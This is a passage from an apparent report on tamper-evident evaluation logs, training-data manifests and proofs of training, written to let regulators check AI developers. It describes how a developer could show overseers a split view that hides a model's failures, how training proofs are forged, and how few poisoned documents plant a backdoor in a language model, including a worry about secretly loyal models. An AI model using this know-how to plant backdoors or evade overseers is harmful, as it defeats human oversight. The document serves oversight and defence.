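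| Entries in the log | Hash chain | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 hashes (16 KB) | 10 hashes (320 bytes) |
| 1 million | 500,000 hashes (16 MB) | 20 hashes (640 bytes) |
| 80 million | 40 million hashes (1.3 GB) | 27 hashes (864 bytes) |

A chain would be enough for M's 400 conversations. The tree becomes useful when the log records everything a deployed system does, or when the overseer should see only a few entries. Both methods assume that everyone has the same root or final hash. A dishonest keeper could send different hashes to different people, which is called a split view.

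### Crosby and Wallach's test

Laurie and colleagues' tree is nearly the same as one that Crosby and Wallach designed for logs whose keeper nobody trusts. In their design, the computers that produce entries send them to the keeper, which adds each one to the tree and returns a signed root. The senders immediately pass these roots to auditors, who ask the keeper for inclusion and consistency proofs. The design requires at least one honest auditor.

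To test it, they collected four million log entries from 13 servers in their university department over 106 hours, and replayed them 20 times to get 80 million. Their program ran on one core of a 2.4 GHz Intel Core 2 Duo and could add 1,750 entries a second. Signing the roots took 83% of the processing time, and moving the signing to other processors raised the speed to 10,500 entries a second. They estimated that signing only one root in 16 would allow about 17,000. The 13 servers together had produced about ten entries a second.

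An inclusion proof for a random entry among the 80 million took about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain. The proofs were larger than the minimum in the table partly because each hash came with 20 bytes of labels for searching the log. The program could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent entries, which were in memory, but only 32 a second for old entries it had to find on disk. The entries took up 14.0 GB, and the tree added 13.6 GB, or about 170 bytes for each entry. The tree nearly doubled the size of this log because the entries were short. It needs the same space for an entry of any length, so it would add very little to the size of a log of complete conversations.

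These speeds are only a rough guide because the program used SHA-1 and 1024-bit signatures, which are too weak for a new system. But even this old setup could have added and signed M's 400 entries in about a quarter of a second, so processing time is not a good reason to leave an evaluation log unprotected.

The proofs only help if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if a keeper knows nobody will check a particular root, they can safely tamper with the entries that only that root covers. They suggest that auditors could check roots at random, which would almost certainly catch a keeper who tampers regularly. Random checks are less reassuring for safety claims, where one change may be enough to support a false claim. If auditors check a tenth of the roots, a keeper who tampers under 20 of them has a 12% chance of escaping, but one who tampers under a single root has a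 90% chance. Before an important decision, such as whether to release M, it would be better to check every root.

The labels in the tree can help a regulator check that it has seen every flagged failure. Suppose the testing software flags each entry in which M gave prohibited help, flags every branch above such an entry, and includes the flags in what it hashes. When the regulator asks for all flagged entries, the developer sends those entries in full and only the hashes and flags for the remaining branches. If none of the remaining branches has a flag, the regulator knows the list is complete without reading any of the refusals. The list will still leave out any failure that the grading program mistook for a refusal.

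A keeper can use the same labels to delete old entries and prove that it deleted only the ones it was allowed to. Crosby and Wallach tested this on the four million original entries by deleting all but those from one server, which removed 98% of the entries in 14 seconds. This could help a developer that must delete users' personal data but keep its safety findings.

### Write-once storage and access controls

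Hashes and signatures can't bring back a lost record. If someone deletes M's log, the regulator can use the stored root to tell that the developer no longer has the original, but not to recover the nine failures. Schneier and Kelsey say that only hardware can prevent deletion, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Merkle trees suit write-once storage well because the hash of a full branch never changes, so the software can record it permanently.

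Access controls take less work to set up. A developer can let the testing software add entries to a log without letting it edit them, and can give the power to delete entries to someone outside the team that wants M released. This prevents accidents and makes it harder for one employee to tamper, but it doesn't restrain whoever sets the permissions. Copying the log to several computers in different places also helps protect against deletion, unless the same administrator controls all of them.

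None of this proves much to an outsider. If a developer says it keeps M's log on a write-once disc, the regulator can't tell from the disc's contents whether it is the original. The developer could have copied an edited log to a new disc and destroyed the first one. A list of current permissions doesn't show who could edit the log last month, and the developer's own staff probably made the list.

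A stored log is more convincing when someone other than the developer controls the storage. The regulator could collect the disc at the end of each day, or the testing software could send each entry directly to a computer that the regulator runs. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that their scheme would be unnecessary with a fast and reliable connection to a trusted computer. But a developer may refuse to send logs that contain its customers' private data or working attacks on its model. It has much less reason to refuse to send a root, since 32 bytes reveal almost nothing about the conversations. If the regulator has the root from the day of the test, an edited log on a replacement disc won't match it.

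## What if the log's keeper is the one who cheats?

The developer usually keeps M's log and sends out the roots itself. It can therefore run two logs and give each reader roots from the one it wants that reader to believe, which is called a split view.

### Two valid logs

Suppose the red team makes 100 attempts a day for four days, and every evening the developer signs a root and sends it to the regulator. The first day goes well, but on the second, M gives prohibited help in attempt 137. Before sending that evening's root, the developer copies the log and changes attempt 137 to a refusal in the copy. It then adds each new attempt to both logs, changing six later failures to refusals in the copy.

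```
             →  R_200  →  R_300  →  R_400    developer's own log: 9 failures
    R_100
             →  S_200  →  S_300  →  S_400    regulator's log:     2 failures
```

All the regulator's checks succeed. The regulator's four roots are consistent with one another because the copy has only grown since the first evening. The developer can give a valid inclusion proof for any entry in the copy, including the false refusal at 137. The real log passes the same checks, and the developer's engineers can use it to find out what is wrong with M.

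The developer can never merge the two logs again, because no valid consistency proof connects R_200 to S_300. Once the developer gives someone a root from one log, it must give them all later roots from that same log.

An outside copy of the root exposes later edits but not this split view. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets out the evidence that common claims need. For a claim that logs are complete and tamper-proof, that evidence includes a check against a checkpoint (a signed root) that another party holds. Here the regulator holds the checkpoint, but that checkpoint is S_400, which matches the log the regulator sees.

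### Comparing and publishing roots

Suppose the red-teamer behind attempt 137 asked for R_200 that same evening. If they later compare it with the regulator's root, they will find that the two differ, even though the developer signed both and both cover 200 entries. An honest keeper never signs two different roots for the same number of entries, so the signatures alone are strong evidence of cheating, although the developer might claim that somebody stole its key.

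The readers need a way to communicate that the developer doesn't control. *Fortress* (2026) describes this problem for a server that passes messages between its users. If the server shows Alice and Bob different versions of a post, it can also intercept the messages in which they would compare them. Signing those messages doesn't help if Alice has to get Bob's public key from the same server. A regulator and a red-teamer can compare roots by telephone. The red-teamer's contract may forbid disclosing anything about the test, but it could make an exception for roots.

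If nobody outside the company has a root from the real log, the regulator has nothing to compare the company's log against, and so can't distinguish the seven refusals from records that were false from the start.

If the developer has to publish every root in a place it can't edit, such as a printed newspaper, readers don't need to know about each other. But they have to agree on the place beforehand, or the developer could publish R_400 in one newspaper and S_400 in another.

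A published root also helps date a record. In trusted timestamping, a service receives a file's hash, adds the time and signs both, which shows that the file existed by then. This would expose a developer that chose M's 1% limit after the test and backdated the memo, if the service is honest. In 1990 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linked timestamping so that people would have to trust the service less. The service puts the hashes it receives into a hash chain and regularly publishes the latest value, so it can't add a memo with last month's date without contradicting values it has already published.

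However, a timestamp doesn't show that the memo was the only one. The developer could timestamp one memo with a limit of 1% and another with a limit of 3%, then present whichever one M meets. To prevent this, the overseer could ask for the memo's hash before the test begins.

### Seals in nuclear facilities

Nuclear inspectors already work with operators they don't fully trust. Agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency seal containers and rooms so they can tell whether anyone has opened them since the last visit. Newer seals are electronic and record, for example, exactly when someone disconnected a fiber-optic cable. But some countries forbid electronic transmission from sensitive sites, so the records may stay in the building until the next inspection. Until then, the seal could fail or a well-funded attacker could alter its memory.

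*Smart Gateways Enhanced with Blockchain-Derived Techniques to Enable the Detection of Alterations* (Spigolon, Sachy and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype for such sites, built at the European Commission's research center. A small computer in the facility collects events from the seals, checks each seal's signature and adds the events to a Merkle tree. It regularly publishes the tree's root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain and no single organization controls.

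The researchers then attacked their own log. When they changed or deleted an event, the events no longer matched the tree. When they erased the whole log and rebuilt it without the unwanted events, the new tree was valid, and the tampering could be detected only by comparing the tree with the roots published earlier. For sites with no outside connection, they suggest storing the roots on a separate write-once device, so inspectors can copy them at each visit.

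The seals were simulations that replayed 65 prepared events, so the tests are weak evidence of how the system would hold up against a hostile government. They show that it can run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card. The inspectors have an advantage over M's regulator, because each seal signs its own events before the gateway handles them. M's log usually comes from a computer that the developer controls, so the developer can change a result before anything signs it.

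### Witnesses

Publishing a root helps only if readers look it up. Witnesses can do the comparison for them. A witness is an independent party that checks and countersigns the state of a log:

1. The developer sends the witness its new signed root, with a consistency proof from the last root that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness countersigns the new root and stores it in place of the old one.

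The regulator then accepts only roots with enough countersignatures. A witness never needs to see the entries and stores just one root for each log, so the work takes few resources. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes adding three witnesses, two of which must sign, to a public directory of encryption keys. This added less than a second to each update.

A witness who has signed S_200 will refuse to sign R_300, because the developer can't supply a consistency proof. Suppose M's log has five witnesses and the regulator requires three signatures. A split view then needs six signatures, three for each version, but five honest witnesses can provide only five, since each signs one version. The developer needs only one colluding witness to make up the difference. That witness signs both versions, two honest witnesses sign the regulator's version, and the other two sign the developer's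 own.

In general, if there are n witnesses and k must sign, a split view needs 2k − n colluding witnesses, or none if that number is zero or less. With five witnesses:

| Signatures required | Colluding witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Some honest mistakes have the same effect as collusion. A witness might let a hacker steal its key, or restore an old backup and lose track of the last root it signed. Offline witnesses don't help the developer cheat, but if three of the five are offline, even an honest developer can't get a root accepted.

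On the mailing list of Sigsum, a public log project, Möller recommends requiring more than two-thirds of the witnesses, for example four out of five. Policies in use may be weaker. Dahlberg (2025) suggested requiring 8 of 15 witnesses for one log, and Möller pointed out that a dishonest log operator would need to compromise only one witness. Möller still thought this a reasonable start. The 15 witnesses were devices of the same type, so an attacker who got in through a software update could probably take over all of them as easily as one.

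Those devices also share a sponsor. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, volunteers around the world maintain them, but the whole network relies on the reputation of a single team, Google's TrustFabric. Fifteen such witnesses may not be much better than one. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental format for evidence about AI decisions, doesn't accept a different key as proof of independence, because one person can control several keys. The overseer has to decide which witnesses count as independent.

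For M, it would be safer if the regulator chose the witnesses, from organizations that don't share funders or software. Everyone who relies on the log should use the same list of witnesses. If the regulator trusts one group and the board another, the developer can show each group its own version of the log without any collusion. The regulator could also accept three signatures during the test but require all five before M's release. The developer could then get a false version past the regulator and the real log past anyone else only if three witnesses signed both.

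### Certificate Transparency

The best-known test of public logs has been on the web. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. This system is weak because any authority the browser trusts can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes this as the wake-up call that led to Certificate Transparency.

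Under this system, authorities send new certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, typically within a day. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with promises from at least two logs. Monitors read the logs and alert website owners to certificates they didn't order. An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but the certificate is hard to use in secret.

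Certificate authorities take part in logging in large part because browsers can reject their certificates. Google's Chrome began requiring the authority Symantec to log all its new certificates in June 2016, after the discovery that Symantec had issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Chrome extended the rule to every authority in 2018. A regulator could similarly refuse any evaluation result that isn't in a log.

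A logged problem can still go unnoticed. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address for a Cloudflare service that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. All 12 were in public logs. Cloudflare, which runs its own logs and sells monitoring to others, learned about them only when outsiders raised the alarm in September 2025. Its monitoring didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, its filters were too weak to pick out suspicious certificates, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because there were so many. Staff then misfiled the first two reports.

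Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service don't, so the certificates would still have worked with those programs if Fina had kept them out of the logs.

These cases are good evidence that outsiders can find bad entries in a log, sometimes after a long delay, but much weaker evidence about split views. Browsers typically accept a log's promise without checking an inclusion proof. Valsorda considers the newer logs with witnesses better protected, but those logs are young. According to Transparency.dev, Google's team was still preparing its production witness in April 2026.

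### SCITT: receipts for signed statements

Certificate Transparency logs only certificates. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a design for logging signed statements about almost any product. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which is called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust.

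The red team could sign a statement that gives the hash of M's weights, the root of the evaluation log and the number of failures, and send it to a transparency service, an organization that keeps an append-only log. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its published rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. The receipt is an inclusion proof signed by the service, so the regulator can check it without contacting the service.

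Each statement names its subject, so the regulator can look up everything registered about M. If the red team reports nine failures and the developer later registers a corrected figure of two, the regulator will see both and can ask why the number changed.

Birkholz and colleagues warn, though, that the order of statements in the log needn't match the order in which people signed them, so it doesn't show whether the developer approved M before or after the test. They also note that registration doesn't make a statement true, and that an issuer can register some statements and hold back others. They advise overseers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service the overseers trust. This makes an unregistered result harder to use, but it doesn't reveal test runs that the developer never mentions.

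The service that keeps the log might itself cheat by showing different logs to different people, which is called a split view. The standard forbids this but lets each service choose how to prevent it. A developer that ran its own service could still create a split view, so the overseer should ask who runs the service and who witnesses it. The red team can also register the same statement with several services.

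It's unclear whether anyone uses SCITT for AI evidence yet. Microsoft runs a public ledger based on it, but for software signatures. Several individual drafts, which the IETF has not adopted as standards, propose AI versions. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) would have an independent custodian keep records of what AI agents do, because a company that runs an agent can change its own logs. *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (Kamimura, 2026) covers records of AI systems refusing requests, and *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) covers agents' actions.

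### What a public log gives away

A developer that doesn't want to expose customers' data or working attacks on M can publish only hashes of the entries and show the entries themselves to the regulator. It should add random data to predictable records, such as M's failure count, before hashing them, so that nobody can guess the records from their hashes.

Publishing only hashes also lets a developer delete harmful or private material later, even though the log is permanent. Valsorda warns that the original must be safely stored before its hash goes into the log. If the developer loses a red-team finding, outsiders can't tell whether it was lost or the developer is refusing to hand it over.

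Hashing the entries doesn't hide when they arrive or how many there are. Birkholz and colleagues note that an analyst could work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. A competitor who saw thousands of new entries in a week might guess that a launch was near. The developer could publish roots at fixed times and add dummy entries to disguise the volume. But the real volume is useful to an overseer. If a 400-attempt test leaves 1,600 entries, for example, the developer may have run it four times. One solution is to tell only the regulator which entries are dummies.

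### Who would watch?

Witnesses don't read a log of AI evaluations, so they can't tell whether it contains false results. Someone else has to read it, but Transparency.dev's *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log* observes that people often "put everything in the log and stop there."

Website owners are well placed to monitor certificate logs, since they know which certificates they ordered and suffer if someone impersonates them. No member of the public knows what M's log ought to contain. The red-teamers come closest, because each of them knows which of their own attempts succeeded and could check that the log includes those attempts with the right scores. But some work for the developer, and the others may want it to hire them again. Outside researchers could compare roots and count entries, but they couldn't judge the answers without seeing them.

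That leaves the regulator, or an auditor it appoints, with confidential access to the entries. It would need to decide in advance what should raise an alarm, such as a changed score or a second result for the same test, because people soon stop reading alerts that are nearly always harmless. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* quotes a customer who switched off alerts on all their sites after too many notices about routine renewals and "wasn't even actually reading them by the end." A developer that runs thousands of automated tests a day could also overwhelm an auditor. The auditor could ask each red-teamer for a private list of their successful attempts and check those entries first. For M, that would mean reading nine conversations instead of 400.

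## Can a developer show what a model was trained on?

A good evaluation result for M means little if M learned the test's answers in advance, so the regulator also needs to know what M was trained on. Suppose the developer submits ten million documents and the regulator approves them. Hashes can reveal whether somebody altered the documents afterwards, but not whether they contained malicious text from the start or whether the developer trained M on something else.

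### Has the dataset changed since its approval?

A manifest is a list of every file in a dataset, with the hash of each:

```
web-0001.txt         H(web-0001.txt)
web-0002.txt         H(web-0002.txt)
...
refusals-0001.txt    H(refusals-0001.txt)
```

The regulator signs the manifest and keeps a copy. Later, anyone with the files can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the manifest. An edited file has a different hash, a deleted file leaves an entry with no matching file, and an inserted file has no entry.

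Developers also change datasets for good reasons, such as removing duplicates or personal data. They can issue a new manifest after each step and add it to the log of filters and transformations that Banerjee and Aarne recommend. Investigators can then work out which step let bad data in. If the program used for a step always gives the same output for the same input, the regulator can rerun it on a few files and check that the hashes of the output match the new manifest.

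*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows why the manifest has to cover the data itself. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, many large image datasets are just lists of links with captions, and everyone who wants to train a model downloads the images again. But website addresses expire when their owners stop paying, and anybody can then buy an address and put different images at the old links. The list stays the same, so a signature on it would still be valid.

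Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought them control of 0.01% of the images listed in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of 400 million. Earlier experiments had found this share large enough for some attacks. With $1,000, the researchers could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they studied. They call this split-view poisoning. The website's new owner supplies the false version while the keeper of the list is honest, unlike the split views that a dishonest log keeper creates.

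The remedy is to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image next to its link, so that the downloading software can discard any image that doesn't match. This stops the attack for every image that somebody hashed before the attacker changed it, but it also discards images that a website has merely cropped, resized or saved in another format. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of 3.3 million images with what the same links led to in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of these harmless images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

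After the researchers contacted the datasets' maintainers, six of the ten began publishing SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the most widely used downloading tool, that checks the hashes. Two older datasets had included hashes from the start, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping its own copy of everything it downloads and making the manifest from that copy.

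### Was the dataset sound to begin with?

Data poisoning means planting examples in a training dataset to change how the resulting model behaves. One common aim is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests usually miss it because they don't include the trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Earlier research had assumed so, which would make large models hard to poison. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). As standard, the researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the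 largest models. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much.

Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size tested, but with 100 it failed. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The attack was about equally effective on both, although the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the larger model.

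Souly and colleagues tested gibberish output, a narrow behavior, because it is easy to measure. In smaller experiments, they made one model switch from English to German and another comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, but they didn't test whether a backdoor from early training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. More complex behaviors may also need more examples, so 250 may not be enough for every backdoor.

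If the regulator's ten million documents include 250 poisoned ones like these, the manifest lists their hashes with all the others, and the dataset passes every later check. If an engineer finds the poisoned documents and deletes them, the check fails because the cleaned dataset no longer matches the manifest.

Poison can get into a dataset even when its source has careful editors. Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, which publishes a snapshot of all its English articles twice a month. The software copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could make a malicious edit shortly before an article's turn. Even if an editor undid it an hour later, the snapshot would keep it permanently, and a hash of the snapshot would verify the malicious version. From the history of past edits, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, although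 bans and limits on editing would probably reduce this. They suggested delaying each snapshot's release and applying any corrections that trusted moderators make before then. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Filters can remove some poison before training, but they would have to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a 5-trillion-parameter model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker needs to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through, and those 250,000 are still only about 0.0003% of the text. This assumes 250 would be enough to poison a model almost 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested. But it also assumes the filter never removes harmless text, and a filter strict enough to catch 99.9% of poison would probably remove a lot.

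Somebody could also tamper with the filter. Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly planting samples known to be malicious, because a filter that suddenly lets them through may have been replaced or weakened.

Once somebody discovers poisoned files, investigators can use the manifest to find every version of the dataset that contained them and every model trained on one of those versions. If the version that the regulator signed already contained the files, investigators can also rule out anyone who first gained access after the signing.

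### Did the developer train on this dataset?

Even if the dataset is clean and unchanged, the developer could have secretly trained M on the 400 test requests as well. The finished weights don't include a list of the training data. Researchers have tried to infer what a model was trained on by testing the finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that such tests can't reliably confirm or refute that training included a particular record, so better evidence has to come from the training run.

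In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment, and records which data it used between checkpoints and in what order.
2. A verifier chooses some of the segments between checkpoints.
3. For each one, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

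The two results are rarely identical, because computer chips round numbers in slightly different ways. The verifier therefore accepts a difference that is small relative to how much the weights changed during the segment.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge the record with less computation than training takes. A forger who already has the final weights can work backward from them, either by choosing a supposedly random starting point close to them or by designing training data that pushes the weights toward their final values. A forger can also join the start of one run to the end of another, leaving out whatever the second model learned before the join.

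Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set themselves a harder problem, which they call proof-of-training-data. Their method should work even if the developer is willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original training. To stop forgers from working backward, they calculate a number called a seed from the dataset:

```
seed = H( H(d_1) || H(d_2) || ... || H(d_n) || r )
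```

Here d_1 to d_n are the documents and r is a short random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents, so changing one character in one document changes both. A forger can't design a document to suit a particular moment in training, because adding it would change the starting weights and reorder the other documents.

Choi and colleagues also use the fact that a language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has never seen. This advantage is greatest right after the model trains on the text, and then fades. The verifier can test 1% of the documents in each segment to check that the advantage appears at the right checkpoint. Together with the seed, this check takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any segments the verifier reruns.

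They tested these methods mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, using a training run divided into 18 segments. When they joined two runs, the later checkpoints showed no memorization of data from the earlier segments. The checkpoints they invented to smooth over the join also lacked the usual pattern. The test also detected segments in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

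Secret additions are harder to find, because the verifier can't test whether a model remembers a document that nobody has disclosed. Rerunning a segment exposed an extra 5% of data from a different source, but the verifier has to choose the right segment. Choi and colleagues say a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and their methods can't yet detect backdoors.

M's 400 test requests would probably go undetected too. Each segment in the experiment had about 490 million tokens, so 5% was about 25 million. If each request and its answer took 500 tokens, all 400 would total 200,000, less than a hundredth of that 25 million. They would be a larger share of the smaller datasets that developers use later in training to teach a model to refuse requests. But some of that later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. The method doesn't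 apply there, because the data doesn't exist beforehand and nobody can calculate a seed from it.

The verifier also needs the data, the weights, the code and suitable hardware. A regulator might get all this, but the developer's customers almost certainly won't.

### Proofs of training since 2025

A verifier has to accept small differences, and an attacker can exploit this. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) built an attack that alters each training step just enough to change the model's behavior while staying within the accepted differences. It got past proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one setting each. Their own method compares gradients, which determine how each step changes the weights. It sets the limit on accepted differences by measuring how much honest runs differ on different chips. None of their attacks succeeded against this method, and its checks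 added a computing overhead of 14.3%.

Su and colleagues designed OVIG for a company that pays someone else to adapt a model, so the company fixes the data and settings in advance. For M, the regulator would have to approve them before training began. OVIG is also meant to catch only deviations large enough to show up in the gradients.

Another possibility is that the developer invents part of the record. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have the developer publish a Merkle root of its checkpoints after each pass through the data. Only then does a public random value determine which segments the verifier will rerun, so the developer can't prepare just those. If a fraction s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier reruns k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least:

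```
1 − (1 − s)^k
```

If a tenth of the segments are fabricated, 20 checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a thousand is fabricated, the chance falls to 2%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fabrication without rerunning anything, using statistics from each training step, but none of their detectors worked when the forger copied statistics from a genuine run. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trained its own model for comparison. That would be impractical for a large model. The spot checks took less than 1.5 seconds per run and seem more promising.

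Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, worked with much larger models, from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. (A "witness" here is a record of training, not an independent party that countersigns a log.) Their software adds an entry to a signed, append-only chain at every training step. Each entry contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the step and a hash of the data. The software also reruns a random 1% of the steps. Training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. A verifier with the full training data can use the chain to check that a document was included in training or that it was left out.

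Suppose the developer secretly adds M's 400 test requests to the training data, and rerunning an altered step always exposes the change. If the requests are spread over 400 steps, checking 1% of steps has a 98% chance of catching at least one altered step. If the developer packs them into 40 steps, the chance is only 33%. Liu and Sharma's experiments spread the additions evenly, which makes them easier to catch. A regulator could ask for more checks, but these would slow training further.

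The fast version has a more serious problem when the developer is the suspect, because it runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate the program that signs the entries because its code is deliberately scrambled. That protection may be enough for the public leaderboard of research models they built, but it seems too weak against a company with skilled engineers and a product launch at stake.

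*PoTS* (2025) has an auditor check each step during training, so they can stop a poisoned run early. But its tests poisoned 10% to 75% of a batch, the examples a model learns from in one step. This is far easier to notice than 250 poisoned documents scattered through billions of tokens.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, so nobody would need to trust the developer's computers or see the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such a proof can cover every step of training on a dataset whose hash the developer has already published. It calls fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, the natural place to start, because the developer can train a small add-on and leave the rest of the model fixed. Speed is the main obstacle. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just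 under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer trained M on the declared data. If that data included reworded versions of the 400 test requests, the proof would still be valid, so somebody would have to search the data for them.

### What developers keep and disclose

Official advice concentrates on protecting the dataset. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and international partners published *AI Data Security* (2025). According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, it covers risks from data suppliers, poisoning and data drift (gradual changes that leave a model out of date), and gives ten steps for handling data. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) lists digital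 signatures on trusted revisions, provenance tracking and trusted infrastructure among the guidance's recommendations. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defense companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. These measures would help a developer protect its data, but they wouldn't show anyone else what the developer trained on.

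*Atlas* (2025) describes a way to link the records from different stages. At each stage, such as filtering or training, software produces an attestation, a signed statement of how a file was made. Each attestation includes the hashes of the attestations for the input files. A regulator could start from M's weights and follow the chain of attestations back through the training run and the filtered dataset to the original downloads, and would notice if someone had replaced an attestation. But a developer that controls the software and its signing keys could produce a flawless chain for a run that never took place. Proofs of training could close this gap by testing whether the recorded run really produces M's weights.

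Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that AI companies should track all their training data in a tamper-proof way. The author's main concern is that someone could use poisoned data to make a powerful model secretly loyal to them, and that the model could pass this loyalty on to its successors. Complete tracking would force an attacker to get the poisoned data past the filters, rather than adding it where no filter or auditor ever sees it. The author expects that auditing finished models without tracking the data will eventually be insufficient, and suspects that frontier companies do little more than such audits today. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note, and the author presents no evidence about particular companies' practices.

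Tracking the data should be affordable. Keeping the weights is expensive, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that saving a full record of every training step would create major storage problems. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, saving the weights after each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes, while saving them every thousand steps would take 200 terabytes. The training text would take only about 80 terabytes, at 20 tokens per parameter and four bytes per token. Cost is therefore a poor reason for not keeping the data, though a developer may have legal or privacy reasons to delete some of it.

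Public disclosure of training data is much rarer than any of this would require. In August 2025, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 2026) collected the descriptions of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Only 136,890 of the descriptions (7.1%) listed a training dataset in the field meant for it. An earlier study put the figure at about 14%.

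The 7.1% includes many models that nobody seems to use, since fewer than 150,000 had received even one "like" from another user. Among the liked models and the models they were built from, Jewitt and colleagues could link about 26% to a dataset, counting datasets declared only for an earlier model in the chain. These declarations are only names that the uploader typed in, and the researchers could match 10,193 of the 12,514 different names to a dataset on the site. A name without a hash doesn't show which version of the dataset the developer used, and nobody has to check that the developer used the dataset at all.

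Missing information carries over to later models. Almost 30% of the models on the site name another model as their starting point. A developer that fine-tunes another developer's model can keep a perfect manifest of its own data, but if the original developer disclosed nothing, neither the new developer nor the regulator can tell what the model had already been trained on.

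## How can overseers know that the tested model is the released model?

Suppose M's training data was clean and M really did fail only 2 of 400 attempts. That result belongs to one particular set of files. The public will use whichever files the developer's registry points to on release day, and those may be different. M's registry entry might look like this:

```
name       M
version    7
files      storage/models/m-7/
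label      "champion" = version 7
approval   approved
```

Someone with access to the storage could replace the weights in the m-7 folder without changing the entry. Someone who can edit labels could point "champion" at version 8, which the red team never saw. The approval may be even easier to fake, because a text tag like MLflow's looks the same whether a safety board or an engineer typed it.

Developers often move labels and update files for good reasons, so an alert for every change would mostly produce false alarms. The regulator would do better to compare the files themselves.

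### Names that change hands

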